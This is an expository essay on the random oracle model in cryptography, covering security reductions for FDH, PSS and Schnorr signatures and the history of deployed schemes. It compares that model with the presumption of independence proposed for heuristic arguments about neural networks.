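# The random oracle model as a precedent for heuristic arguments about neural networks

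## What does it mean to treat a fixed computation as random?

The random oracle model is a setting for security proofs in cryptography. A proof in this model replaces a scheme's hash function with a function chosen at random and shows that the resulting scheme resists attack. The hash function in a real scheme is a short public program, so applying the proof to that scheme relies on the hope that the program behaves enough like a random function for the scheme to remain secure. Cryptographers have worked this way since the early 1990s, mostly with good results, although some schemes are provably secure with a random function and insecure with every real program in its place.

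Some researchers now want to treat neural networks in a similar way. A trained network is also a fixed computation, usually far too large to analyse exactly. One way to estimate its average behaviour is to treat its internal quantities as unrelated until somebody points out a relation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe this reasoning in general terms in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) and give neural networks as their main reason for studying it. One of their worked examples is a hash function, so the two fields can be compared on a single calculation.

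### Hash functions

A hash function takes an input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called a digest. When someone signs a long contract electronically, they sign its digest, and a recipient can recompute the digest to tell whether anybody has altered the text. SHA-256, one of the standard hash functions, accepts any message shorter than $2^{64}$ bits and returns 256 bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies it in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012). NIST calls the algorithms in the standard secure because it is computationally infeasible to find either a message that matches a given digest or two different messages with the same digest.

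The program pads the message, cuts it into 512-bit blocks, and expands the sixteen 32-bit words of each block into a schedule of 64 words. It then runs 64 rounds, each of which mixes one word of the schedule and one constant into eight 32-bit registers. The rounds use operations that any processor has: AND, NOT, XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1), shifts, rotations, and addition modulo $2^{32}$. The constants look like noise, but they are the first 32 bits of the fractional parts of the cube roots of the first 64 primes. The starting values of the registers come in the same way from the square roots of the first eight primes.

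SHA-256 is deterministic, so everyone who runs it on the same message gets the same digest. The "probability" that the digest of a particular message begins with a zero is either 0 or 1, and anyone with a laptop can check which. The digests look jumbled, and nobody knows a useful way to predict one without running the program. But their unpredictability reflects what people have managed to find in a public piece of code, not any randomness in it.

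### The random oracle model

A random oracle is an idealized hash function whose outputs really are random. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, define it as a function obtained by choosing every bit of every output uniformly and independently. It is like an enormous table with a row for each possible input, filled in once with fair coin tosses and then left unchanged. Every party, including the attacker, can look up any row, and a repeated query gets the same answer.

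Nobody can write a random oracle's table in compact form. Even restricted to 256-bit inputs and outputs, the table has $2^{256}$ rows and takes up $2^{264}$ bits. Because every possible table is equally likely, no encoding shortens a typical one. The specification of SHA-256, by contrast, fills a few pages. Bellare and Rogaway acknowledged that a real hash function cannot truly be like a random function, because it has a short description.

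They had a practical reason for treating a fixed function as random, which was that people expect a good hash function to have many properties. Their examples for MD5, a hash function then in common use with 128-bit digests, included that nobody can find an input equal to its own digest, or an input whose digest contains more than 120 ones. No formal definition captured more than a small part of what MD5 seemed to offer. A random function has all these properties at once, so a proof that assumes a random function can use whichever properties it needs.

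In Bellare and Rogaway's method, a designer first proves a protocol secure in a world where all parties share a random oracle, then replaces every call to the oracle with a call to a concrete hash function. Fiat and Shamir had already reasoned with a public random oracle in the 1980s, but Bellare and Rogaway made this an explicit method and applied it widely. The method allowed faster schemes. Under the basic provably secure approach to public-key encryption at the time, the sender had to evaluate a slow function once for every bit of the message. Bellare and Rogaway gave a scheme that needs one such evaluation per message, plus some fast hashing.

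The second step, which cryptographers call instantiation, has no proof. Bellare and Rogaway described it as "a heuristic whose success we trust from experience". They also required the protocol to be "independent" of the hash function that replaces the oracle, and deliberately left that word undefined. They noted that it is easy to design an unnatural protocol around a particular hash function so that it is provably secure with a random oracle but insecure with that hash function.

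Even natural protocols require some care in choosing the function. Because of MD5's structure, someone who knows only the length and digest of a message can compute the digests of certain longer messages that begin with it. In a random oracle, the digests of the shorter and longer messages are chosen independently, so knowing one doesn't help to compute the other. Bellare and Rogaway therefore advised against using unmodified MD5 and suggested variants such as truncating its output or restricting the length of its inputs.

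### Why a secret key does not fill the gap

Cryptography has a well-understood substitute for random functions. A pseudorandom function is a family of efficiently computable functions, one for each value of a short random string called the seed or key. No efficient algorithm can tell a member of the family from a truly random function just by querying it. Such a function seems to be what instantiation requires, since it has a short description and looks random.

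A pseudorandom function is guaranteed to be hard to distinguish from a random one only while its seed stays secret. Anyone who learns the seed can distinguish them by computing the function at one point and comparing the result with the answer to a query. A hash function used in publicly verifiable signatures cannot depend on a secret, because anyone checking a signature must compute the digest of the signed message, so everyone, including attackers, needs the complete program. Publishing a pseudorandom function's seed would let everyone compute it, but the definition does not cover functions whose seed is public.

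Bellare and Rogaway observed that when the honest parties in a protocol can keep the seed secret, one can usually prove security under standard assumptions without a random oracle. The model is for protocols where they cannot. For future work, they proposed finding an equally useful notion that involves no hidden randomness. Canetti, in *Towards Realizing Random Oracles*, reported that cryptographers had no general mechanism for translating security in the model into security in real life, and could not even say meaningfully what properties such a mechanism should have. Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, then proved that no family of public functions can safely replace the oracle in every scheme.

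A hash function is not random, so the randomness assumption is false as a description of the function. *The Random Oracle Model*, an undated note from the University of Waterloo, explains that it can instead be read as an assumption about the attacker, which may well be true. A proof in the model rules out every attack that uses the hash function only by feeding it inputs and looking at the outputs. It doesn't rule out attacks that exploit how the function computes those outputs.

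### The presumption of independence

Probabilities for fixed facts are familiar in mathematics too. Christiano and colleagues trace many such estimates to one rule. Suppose someone has estimates for two quantities $X$ and $Y$, wants the average of their product, and knows nothing about how the two are related. The presumption of independence is the default

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

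which holds until a reason for correlation comes to light. For two events it becomes $P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B)$. The case for the rule is that a person who must guess, and who has no evidence of a relation, has no more reason to lean towards a positive correlation than towards a negative one. The idea is not new. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated almost the same principle in 2012 as a "basic heuristic".

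Prime numbers show how the rule works and how it can fail. A random integer up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of primes that differ by two. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but the estimate strongly suggests it. The same reasoning fails badly for $x$ and $x+1$. It gives the same count, and so infinitely many pairs, but one of any two consecutive integers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Accounting for parity corrects this estimate. For pairs that differ by two, parity instead raises the estimate, because if $x$ is an odd prime then $x+2$ is also odd. All the known corrections together raise the original figure by about 30%.

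Christiano and colleagues use this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty, chance and defeasibility. Because of chance, a stretch of numbers where the rule predicts one pair of primes may contain none, or three. Defeasibility is the possibility that a new argument overturns the estimate. A probability computed with the rule reflects only chance, so the rule gave "infinitely many neighbouring primes" a probability of 1 even though a new argument could overturn that estimate.

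### Does any input to SHA-256 give all zeros?

An example shared by both fields is whether any of the $2^{256}$ possible 256-bit inputs to SHA-256 has a digest of 256 zeros. Christiano and colleagues use the presumption of independence at three points in their estimate.

If we choose the input bits at random and assume that the inputs to each operation inside the program are independent of one another, the bits in the registers stay unbiased. The XOR of a fair bit with any independent bit is fair. Adding a uniformly random word to any independent word, modulo $2^{32}$, gives a uniformly random word. One of the round operations, called Ch, takes three words and uses each bit of the first to choose between the corresponding bits of the other two. With fair and independent inputs, its output is 1 with probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. Under these assumptions,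 each bit of the program's final output is 0 with probability one half.

Taken literally, the assumption is already false after one round. The registers start at fixed constants, and the first round adds the first word of the message into two of them. Both become uniformly random, but their difference is a known constant. The estimate leaves out this correlation because the remaining 63 rounds are expected to make it negligible.

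Next, assume that the 256 output bits are independent. A given input then produces all zeros with probability $2^{-256}$. If two of the bits were always equal, this probability would double.

Finally, assume that the digests of different inputs are independent of each other. Every one of the $2^{256}$ inputs then misses the all-zeros digest with probability $1-2^{-256}$, and the chance that at least one of them hits it is

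$$1-\left(1-2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}} \approx 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 0.632.$$

The approximation uses the standard limit $(1-1/n)^n \to 1/e$, and for $n = 2^{256}$ it is accurate to at least 75 decimal places. So the best guess is that such an input exists, with a probability of about 63%.

The probability that some 256-bit input gives all zeros depends heavily on how we assume the digests of different inputs are related. If SHA-256 never gave two of these inputs the same digest, they would use up all $2^{256}$ digests, and exactly one input would certainly give all zeros. If all inputs instead shared a single, uniformly random digest, the probability would drop to $2^{-256}$. In both cases, a given input still gives all zeros with probability $2^{-256}$ and the expected number of such inputs is still one, so these two facts alone don't determine the probability that such an input exists.

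A random oracle's output bits are independent by definition, and so are its outputs for different inputs. It follows that about 63% of all functions from 256 bits to 256 bits send at least one input to all zeros. SHA-256 is a single fixed function, so it either sends some 256-bit input to all zeros or it doesn't, and nobody can find out by trying all the inputs. For SHA-256, 63% is a best guess at the probability that such an input exists.

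Hashing one string and seeing that the digest is not all zeros lowers the estimate by roughly $2^{-256}/e$. Christiano and colleagues accept adjustments on that scale, but they would consider an argument that moved the estimate by as much as $2^{-128}$ a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers and hash functions. Moving the estimate that far by trial alone would take around $2^{129}$ failed attempts, far more than anyone can run, so a short argument with the same effect would have to rest on structure in SHA-256 that nobody has yet found.

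Cryptographers usually need to show instead that no attacker can find such an input, even if one exists. This is also easy to show with a random oracle, since an attacker who makes $q$ queries succeeds with probability at most $q/2^{256}$. But an attacker on SHA-256 can also read the code and look for correlations that the calculation left out. Researchers estimating a network's average behaviour need not consider such an attacker, but training may still produce correlations that matter and that their calculation leaves out. Researchers in both fields therefore need to know when a conclusion reached by treating a computation as random holds for the real computation.

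## How does a security proof use a random oracle?

The proof that an attacker is unlikely to find an all-zeros digest assumes nothing beyond the random oracle. Most schemes also depend on a mathematical problem that nobody has proved to be hard, such as factoring a large number, so their security proofs are conditional. Such a proof, called a reduction, shows how to turn any adversary that breaks the scheme into an algorithm that solves the problem. If the problem is hard, then no adversary can succeed.

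The algorithm built in the proof, called the solver below, runs the adversary as a subroutine. An adversary against a signature scheme needs a public key, a signer that signs messages on request, and a random oracle. The solver has to imitate all of these without the secret key. It can do this because the adversary can reach the oracle only by sending queries, which the solver answers.

### What the solver can do with the oracle

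The solver cannot write out a table with $2^{256}$ rows, so it uses lazy sampling, which fills in at most one row per query. When the adversary queries a new input, the solver tosses coins for that row and records the result. If the same query comes again, the solver repeats the recorded answer. The rows of a random oracle are independent, so the adversary cannot tell whether the solver filled in a row at the beginning or only when it was queried.

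The solver also sees every input on which the adversary queries the oracle. Bellare and Rogaway relied on this in the proof for their 1993 encryption scheme, which uses a trapdoor permutation $f$, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can invert. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender picks a random $r$ and sends $f(r)$ together with $G(r) \oplus m$, where $G$ is a random oracle and $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR. An adversary that never queries $G$ at $r$ has no information about the mask $G(r)$, so it can only guess which of two messages the ciphertext contains, and it is right half the time. An adversary that is right with probability $\tfrac12+\lambda$ must therefore query $r$ with probability at least $\lambda$. To invert $f$ at some value $y$, a solver gives the adversary a ciphertext beginning with $y$, applies $f$ to each query, and stops when the result equals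 $y$, because that query is the inverse of $y$.

Finally, the solver can choose answers that help it solve its problem, which cryptographers call programming the oracle. The answers must have the same distribution as those of a random oracle, and the solver cannot change an answer it has already given. For example, it can pick a secret number and compute the oracle's answer from it, as long as the result is uniformly random.

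### The full-domain-hash signature

An RSA key consists of a modulus $N$, which is the product of two large primes, and two exponents $e$ and $d$. Raising a number to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$, modulo $N$, gives back the original number. The owner publishes $N$ and $e$ and keeps $d$ secret. The hard problem is to find the $x$ for which $x^e = y$ modulo $N$, given a random $y$ but not $d$ or the primes. With the toy values $N=33$, $e=3$ and $d=7$, raising 14 to the power $e$ gives 5 modulo 33, because $14^3 = 2744 = 83\cdot 33 + 5$, and raising 5 to the power $d$ gives 14 again.

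The owner could sign a message $m$, written as a number, by computing $m^d$. But *Security Arguments for Digital Signatures and Blind Signatures* (Pointcheval and Stern, 2000) points out that anyone can then pick a number $x$, compute $x^e$, and present $x$ as a valid signature on the "message" $x^e$. Hashing the message first prevents this, since the forger would need a message whose digest equals $x^e$. In the full-domain-hash scheme (FDH), the hash function $H$ spreads messages over the whole range of numbers that RSA works on. The signature on $M$ is $x = H(M)^d$ modulo $N$, and a recipient checks that $x^e = H(M)$.

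The proof must cover a forger that knows $N$ and $e$, makes up to $q_{\text{hash}}$ hash queries, and obtains signatures on up to $q_{\text{sig}}$ messages, each of which it may choose after seeing the earlier answers. The forger wins if it outputs a valid signature on any message it has not asked the signer to sign. *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1996) gives the following reduction. The solver receives $N$, $e$ and a random $y$.

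1. The solver gives $N$ and $e$ to the forger as a public key. It secretly picks a random position $j$ between 1 and $q_{\text{hash}}+q_{\text{sig}}$.
2. When the forger queries the hash of its $i$-th new message $M_i$, the solver picks a random $r_i$ and answers with $r_i^e$ modulo $N$. At position $j$ it answers with $y$ instead, which plants the challenge in the oracle.
3. When the forger asks for a signature on $M_i$, the solver returns $r_i$. This is a valid signature, because $r_i^e$ is exactly what the solver gave as the hash of $M_i$. If the forger asks for a signature on $M_j$, the solver gives up.
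4. The forger outputs a message and a signature $x$. If the message is $M_j$, then $x^e = H(M_j) = y$, so $x$ solves the RSA problem.

If the forger requests a signature on a message it has not hashed, the solver first makes the hash query itself, so signature requests also count towards the number of positions.

With the toy values, suppose the challenge is $y=5$. For an ordinary message, the solver might pick $r=2$, give 8 as the hash, and later give 2 as the signature. For the planted message, it gives 5 as the hash. A forger that signs this message has to output 14, which the solver could not compute by itself if the modulus were of realistic size.

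RSA permutes its range, so $r_i^e$ is uniformly random whenever $r_i$ is. The challenge $y$ is also uniformly random. The forger therefore sees exactly what a random oracle would produce and learns nothing about the position $j$. If it succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, it forges a signature on the planted message with probability at least $\varepsilon/(q_{\text{hash}}+q_{\text{sig}})$. It has only a negligible chance of forging a signature on a message whose hash nobody has queried.

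The solver produces valid signatures without knowing $d$ by choosing each signature first and its digest afterwards. The hash therefore has to cover the full range. A common RSA standard of the time padded a 128-bit MD5 digest with fixed bytes until it was as long as the modulus. At most $2^{128}$ numbers have this form, and neither a random challenge nor a random $r_i^e$ is likely to be one of them, so the solver could not return them as digests. Bellare and Rogaway knew of no attack on the padded scheme, but the RSA assumption could not justify it even with an ideal hash function.

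### How strong is the guarantee?

Let $\delta$ be the highest probability with which anyone can solve the RSA problem in the time available. The reduction then gives

$$\varepsilon \le (q_{\text{hash}}+q_{\text{sig}})\,\delta.$$

Bellare and Rogaway considered a forger that computes $2^{60}$ hashes and sees $2^{30}$ signatures, so the loss factor is about $2^{60}$. Even if $\delta$ is as small as $2^{-61}$, the proof only shows that the chance of a forgery is at most about one half. Such a forger may not exist, but the proof cannot rule one out unless RSA is much harder to invert, which requires a longer modulus and so makes signing slower.

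Coron, in *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash*, reduced the loss without changing the scheme. His solver plants the challenge in many hash answers instead of one. It answers each hash query with $r^e$ with probability $p$, and with $y\,r^e$ otherwise. It knows $r$, so it can sign messages of the first type. A forgery $x$ on a message of the second type satisfies $x^e = y\,r^e$, so dividing $x$ by $r$ gives the root of $y$. With $y=5$ and $r=2$ in the toy example, the planted hash is $5\cdot 8 = 40$, or 7 modulo 33. A valid forgery is 28, and $28/2=14$ is the root of 5.

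The solver succeeds if it can sign every message the forger asks it to sign and the forged message carries the challenge. This happens with probability at least $p^{q_{\text{sig}}}(1-p)$. Setting $p = 1-1/(q_{\text{sig}}+1)$ maximizes this bound and gives a loss factor of about $2.72\,q_{\text{sig}}$. With $2^{30}$ signatures and $\delta=2^{-61}$, the bound on the probability of forgery falls from one half to about one in 790 million. The loss factor no longer depends on the number of hash queries. This is useful because only the attacker's computing power limits that number, whereas a signer can limit the number of signatures by refusing to sign more than, say, $2^{30}$ messages.

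Coron's argument uses the fact that RSA turns products into products, which other trapdoor permutations need not do. In *On the Power of Claw-Free Permutations*, Dodis and Reyzin (2002) observed that the exact security of FDH and similar schemes seems significantly better for special permutations like RSA than for arbitrary ones.

Bellare and Rogaway had instead changed the scheme. In their probabilistic signature scheme (PSS), the signer adds a fresh random seed to each message before hashing it. The solver can then plant the challenge in every hash query the forger makes. To answer a signature request, it picks a seed that the forger has almost certainly not queried and programs the hash to return a value whose root it knows. If the seed is long enough, forging a signature is then hardly easier than inverting RSA. They estimated that FDH with the original proof needs a 3447-bit modulus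 for the guarantee that PSS gives with 1024 bits.

In *Formally Certifying the Security of Digital Signature Schemes*, Zanella Béguelin, Grégoire and colleagues used a computer to check both the original FDH proof and Coron's. Any doubt about what these proofs imply for a deployed scheme is therefore much more about their assumptions, including the random oracle, than about their logic.

### The Fiat–Shamir transform

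Many other signature schemes are built from conversations in which one party proves to another that it knows a secret. Schnorr's identification scheme is a standard example. It uses a large prime $p$, a large prime $\ell$ dividing $p-1$, and a number $g$ whose powers modulo $p$ repeat after exactly $\ell$ steps. The prover's secret is an exponent $s$, and the public key is $v = g^s$ modulo $p$. Recovering $s$ from $v$ is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is hard for suitable $p$ and $\ell$.

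The prover picks a random $k$ and sends the commitment $a = g^k$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $c$. The prover answers with $z = k + cs$ modulo $\ell$, and the verifier checks that $g^z = a\,v^c$ modulo $p$. The random $k$ masks $s$ in the answer, so an honest verifier learns nothing about the secret.

The order of the messages matters. Someone who knows the challenge in advance can choose any $z$, set $a = g^z v^{-c}$, and pass the check without knowing $s$. Someone who can answer two different challenges $c$ and $c'$ after sending the same commitment effectively knows $s$, because subtracting the two answers gives

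$$s = \frac{z-z'}{c-c'} \pmod \ell.$$

For example, if $p=23$, $\ell=11$, $g=2$ and $s=7$, then $v=13$. With $k=3$, the commitment is 8, and the answers to the challenges 4 and 2 are 9 and 6. From these, anyone can compute $s = (9-6)/(4-2) = 3/2 = 7$ modulo 11.

The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the verifier by setting the challenge to a hash of the conversation so far. In a signature scheme the signer also hashes the message, so $c = H(m,a)$, and the signature consists of $a$, $c$ and $z$. The signer computes the challenge alone but, as in the conversation, has to fix $a$ before learning $c$. The transform applies to any three-message identification protocol that leaks nothing to an honest verifier. It is also widely used in practice. Fuchsbauer et al. note that OpenSSL, OpenSSH and GnuPG use EdDSA, a version of Schnorr's signature.

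### Running the forger twice

A forger against Schnorr's signature outputs one valid answer to one challenge, but the solver needs two. Pointcheval and Stern get the second by running the forger again with a different oracle, a technique they call an oracle replay attack.

The solver runs the forger on the public key $v$, answering its hash queries at random, until it outputs a forgery $(m,a,c,z)$. The forger has almost certainly queried $H$ at $(m,a)$, say in its $i$-th query, since otherwise it could only guess $c$. The solver restarts the forger with the same coin tosses and repeats the first $i-1$ answers, so the $i$-th query is again $(m,a)$. This time the solver gives a fresh random answer $c'$, and it answers all later queries afresh too. If the forger succeeds again on the same query, the solver has two answers for one commitment and can compute $s$.

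How often does this work? Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability that the forger succeeds with a forgery on query $i$, so that these probabilities add up to about $\varepsilon$. After a given beginning (the forger's coins and the first $i-1$ answers), both runs have the same chance of success on query $i$, and they are independent of each other. The chance that both succeed is the square of that chance. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so over all beginnings the solver gets two forgeries on query $i$ with probability at least $\varepsilon_i^2$. Adding up the queries gives

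$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{q_{\text{hash}}},$$

with equality when the forger's successes are spread evenly over its queries. The calculation leaves out the tiny probability that $c$ and $c'$ coincide.

Pointcheval and Stern stated their result, the forking lemma, in terms of time. If the forger takes time $T$ and $\varepsilon$ is not negligibly small, their solver finds the discrete logarithm in expected time at most $84480\,q_{\text{hash}}T/\varepsilon$. Bellare and Neven later generalized the lemma to a stand-alone bound on probabilities, according to *An Explicit High-Moment Forking Lemma and its Applications*, and cryptographers use it for a wide variety of schemes.

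The forger may also ask for signatures, which the solver must produce without $s$. The solver picks $c$ and $z$ at random and computes $a = g^z v^{-c}$, as a cheating prover could if it knew the challenge $c$ in advance. It then programs the oracle so that $H(m,a)=c$. This fails only if the oracle already has an answer at $(m,a)$. For a group of about $2^{256}$ elements, $2^{60}$ hash queries and $2^{30}$ signatures, the probability of failure is around $2^{-165}$.

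The squared probability makes the guarantee weaker than for RSA signatures. If $\delta$ now stands for the chance of solving each scheme's underlying problem, the forking argument gives roughly $\varepsilon \le \sqrt{q_{\text{hash}}\,\delta}$. For $2^{60}$ hash queries and $2^{30}$ signatures, the proofs bound the probability of a forgery as follows.

| Scheme and proof | $\delta = 2^{-61}$ | $\delta = 2^{-100}$ |
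|---|---|---|
| FDH, original proof | about 1/2 | about $2^{-40}$ |
| FDH, Coron's proof | about $2^{-30}$ | about $2^{-69}$ |
| PSS, with a long enough seed | about $2^{-61}$ | about $2^{-100}$ |
| Schnorr, forking argument | about 0.7 | about $2^{-20}$ |

### Which steps fail for a fixed public function?

The algebra in these proofs doesn't depend on the oracle. Two answers to one Schnorr commitment reveal the secret no matter which hash function the signer uses. But the steps that produce those answers make no sense once everyone uses SHA-256 or a longer-output function built from it.

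A concrete hash function cannot be lazily sampled, because its specification already determines every digest. A statement such as "the forger has no clue to the position $j$" therefore no longer follows from the randomness of the answers.

With a real hash function, the solver also cannot see the forger's hash queries, because a real attacker computes digests on its own machine. Block (2026), in the cryptography lecture slides *CS 594*, gives this as a reason why proofs with an oracle are often simpler. Even a solver that followed the attacker's code line by line might not find a point where the code evaluates the function on a particular message. The code could mix the hash computation with other work, or use intermediate values that an oracle never reveals.

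Programming would require the solver to tell the forger that the digest of $M_j$ is $y$. With a fixed function, this is almost certainly false, and the forger can check it in microseconds. The reduction gives no guarantee about what the forger does after a false answer. An attack designed around the internal structure of SHA-256 may stop working when the solver supplies other digests, and then it doesn't help the solver.

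The forking argument fails even more plainly when $H$ is a fixed function, because it requires two different values of $H(m,a)$ and there is only one. If the solver reruns the forger with the same coins, it gets the same challenge and signature, so the formula for $s$ becomes $0/0$.

These steps are hard to replace because, in both signature proofs, the solver has to sign messages without the secret key, which the forger must not be able to do. The solver does this by choosing the signature first and adjusting the oracle to fit. If it could sign messages using only the public key and a fixed public hash function, the forger could run the same procedure, and the scheme would be insecure.

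## How have schemes with random-oracle proofs fared in use?

Several of the most widely used public-key schemes have security proofs only in the random oracle model. These proofs don't cover instantiation, the step of replacing the random oracle with a real hash function, so the schemes' history in use is a test of that step. No published attack on the schemes described below exploits the difference between a random oracle and a hash function that cryptographers still consider sound. Attackers and auditors have found weak hash functions and faulty programs, and one standard encryption scheme relied for six years on an incorrect proof.

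### The main deployed schemes

RSA-PSS is the standardized form of Bellare and Rogaway's probabilistic signature scheme. Servers with RSA keys use it to authenticate themselves in TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure websites. The oracle turns the message and a fresh random seed into a number, and the signature is that number's root. In EdDSA and other Schnorr-type signatures, the oracle supplies the challenge.

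RSA-OAEP encrypts short messages, usually keys for a faster cipher. One random oracle turns a random string into a mask that hides the message, and another produces a mask that hides the random string.

In August 2024, NIST published three standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, have security proofs that use random oracles. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a shared key. The sender picks a random string $m$, hashes it with a digest of the recipient's public key, and derives from the result both the shared key and all the randomness used to encrypt $m$. The recipient decrypts $m$, encrypts it again, and substitutes an unrelated key if the two ciphertexts differ. An adversary is unlikely to produce a valid ciphertext without querying the oracle at $m$, so the solver in the proof can use the list of queries to answer decryption requests without the recipient's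 secret key.

ML-DSA is a Fiat–Shamir signature like Schnorr's, but it uses vectors of small integers instead of exponents. The oracle supplies the challenge, and the solver programs the oracle as in the proof for Schnorr's scheme. The signer starts over whenever the answer would leak information about the secret key.

### Weak hash functions

In a random oracle with 128-bit outputs, an attacker needs about $2^{64}$ queries to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. Leurent and Nguyen's *How Risky is the Random-Oracle Model?* reports that by 2009 finding a collision in MD5, which also has 128-bit outputs, took only a few seconds. The attacks control how a difference between two messages spreads through MD5's rounds, and a random-oracle proof leaves out this kind of internal structure. There had even been a proof that finding an MD5 collision would take about $2^{64}$ steps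 if the internal cipher that MD5 uses to mix in each message block were ideal.

Collisions matter because most signature schemes sign a digest rather than the message. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a website. In 2008 researchers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, one harmless and one that gave them the powers of a certificate authority. They had a commercial authority sign the harmless one and copied the signature onto the other. That authority used an RSA format without a random-oracle proof, but the same attack works on any scheme that signs only the digest, including one with a proof.

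SHA-1 has 160-bit outputs, so finding a collision should take about $2^{80}$ steps. Leurent and Nguyen cited an attack that needed $2^{61}$ steps. A team from CWI Amsterdam and Google produced the first actual collision in 2017, using about $2^{63}$ computations of SHA-1.

Users could repair the affected signature schemes by switching to SHA-256 and changing nothing else. Some uses of broken hash functions were not in danger. In 2009, for example, there was still no practical attack on HMAC-MD5, which uses MD5 with a secret key to authenticate messages.

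### From a weak hash function to a broken scheme

A full-domain-hash signature with a 1024-bit modulus needs 1024-bit digests, longer than the output of any standard hash function of the time. Leurent and Nguyen examined several proposals for building a long-output function from one with a shorter output. They compared each with an ideal 1024-bit function, for which finding a collision takes about $2^{512}$ steps and finding a message with a given digest (a preimage) takes about $2^{1024}$.

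| Construction | Collision | Preimage |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare and Rogaway's proposal of 1993 | $2^{67}$ | $2^{68}$ |
| Bellare and Rogaway's proposal of 1996, with MD5 | $2^{106}$ | $2^{166}$ |
| MGF1 with SHA-1, from the PKCS #1 and IEEE P1363 standards | $2^{61}$ | no attack given |

The 1993 proposal cuts the message into blocks, expands each block into a long stream of bits, and XORs the streams together. An attacker looking for a preimage can list $2^{32}$ possible streams for each block. Two such lists contain $2^{64}$ pairs, and about $2^{32}$ of them XOR to zero in their first 32 bits. The attacker keeps those pairs as a new list, combines it with another list made the same way to zero the next 32 bits, and continues until the whole output matches the target. This works no matter which hash function expands the blocks. The resulting message has $2^{31}$ blocks of 128 bits, or about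 34 gigabytes. Finding a collision between much shorter messages, of about 260 kilobytes, takes $2^{84}$ steps.

The 1996 proposal runs MD5 eight times with different prefixes and joins the digests. An attacker who finds 64 collisions in a row for one copy can combine them into $2^{64}$ messages with the same digest, then search these for a collision under the next copy. The amounts of computation in the table are still far from feasible. MGF1 instead puts a counter after the message. Two colliding messages of equal length leave SHA-1 in the same internal state, so they still collide whatever counter follows. Making the output longer therefore adds no protection against collisions. RSA-OAEP and RSA-PSS use MGF1 only on short inputs, so this weakness doesn't break them.

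The damage from a collision depends on details of the scheme that a random-oracle proof may not reflect. In a Rabin signature, the signature is a square root of the digest modulo $N$, and the signer's secret is the factorization of $N$. A digest that has a square root typically has four. Modulo 77, for example, the square roots of 4 are 2, 9, 68 and 75. Anyone who learns both 2 and 9 can subtract them to get 7, a factor of 77. Two roots picked at random reveal a factor half the time.

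A signer who picks roots at random must return the same root each time a message is signed, because two different roots can reveal the factors of the modulus $N$. In 2008 Bernstein proved tight security for a variant of Rabin's scheme that works this way. Leurent and Nguyen noticed that two different messages with the same digest could still get independently chosen roots. An attacker who finds one such collision and obtains both signatures can then factor $N$ with probability one half and sign anything. An identity-based encryption scheme by Boneh, Gentry and Hamburg, in which a user's name serves as a public key, has the same flaw, and a collision there can reveal the master key that produces every user's private key.

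The repair is to choose the root using a secret key and the message's digest, instead of the message itself. Colliding messages then get the same root, so the attacker can transfer a signature from one to the other but cannot recover the key. The original and repaired versions are both provably secure with a random oracle, because an attacker has almost no chance of finding a collision in it.

Similarly, the original PSS hashes the message followed by the random seed. With an iterated hash function such as SHA-1, two colliding messages of equal length still collide once the signer appends a seed, so a signature on one is valid for the other. Putting the seed first would stop this attack and leave the security proof intact.

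Leurent and Nguyen concluded that PSS with a long seed seems more robust than the other paddings they compared. They also showed how choosing a scheme for its tighter proof in the random oracle model could have made a standard more fragile in practice. IEEE P1363 included a Rabin–Williams signature with only a loose proof. If IEEE had replaced it with Bernstein's version, which has a tighter proof, any SHA-1 collision would have exposed users' secret keys.

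### The mistaken proof for OAEP

Bellare and Rogaway presented OAEP in 1994 as a way to build strong encryption from any trapdoor permutation $f$. The sender appends a block of zeros to the message $m$, picks a random $r$, and computes

$$s = (m\,\|\,0\ldots0)\oplus G(r), \qquad t = H(s)\oplus r,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are random oracles and $\|$ joins two strings. The ciphertext is $f(s\,\|\,t)$. The recipient inverts $f$, recovers $r$ as $H(s)\oplus t$, removes the mask $G(r)$, and rejects the ciphertext if the zeros are missing.

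Cryptographers wanted OAEP to withstand an adversary that can obtain the decryption of any ciphertext except the one it is attacking. The solver doesn't have the secret key, so it must answer these requests by searching the adversary's oracle queries. The supposed proof assumed that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without querying $G$ at the right $r$, so the solver could safely reject any ciphertext that did not match a query.

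In *OAEP Reconsidered*, Shoup (2000) found a gap in this argument. The adversary starts with a valid ciphertext that someone else made, and might be able to alter it without learning $r$. Suppose $f$ leaves $s$ readable and encrypts only $t$, and anyone can turn the encryption of $t$ into an encryption of $t\oplus\delta$ for any $\delta$. The adversary then proceeds as follows.

1. It reads $s$ from the target ciphertext and flips some of the message bits, leaving the positions of the zeros alone. Call the result $s'$.
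2. It computes $\delta = H(s)\oplus H(s')$ and changes the encryption of $t$ into that of $t\oplus\delta$. The new ciphertext contains the same $r$ as the old one, because $H(s')\oplus t\oplus\delta = H(s)\oplus t = r$.
3. It asks for the decryption of the new ciphertext. The zeros are intact, so the recipient returns the message with the chosen bits flipped. The adversary flips them back.

This attack never queries $G$ and works even if $G$ and $H$ are perfect random oracles, so the mistake was in the reasoning within the model, not in the use of the model. Nobody had built a trapdoor permutation with exactly these properties, but Shoup showed that OAEP is insecure when used with one that is available as a black box. Therefore, no reduction that treats $f$ as a black box can prove OAEP secure for every trapdoor permutation.

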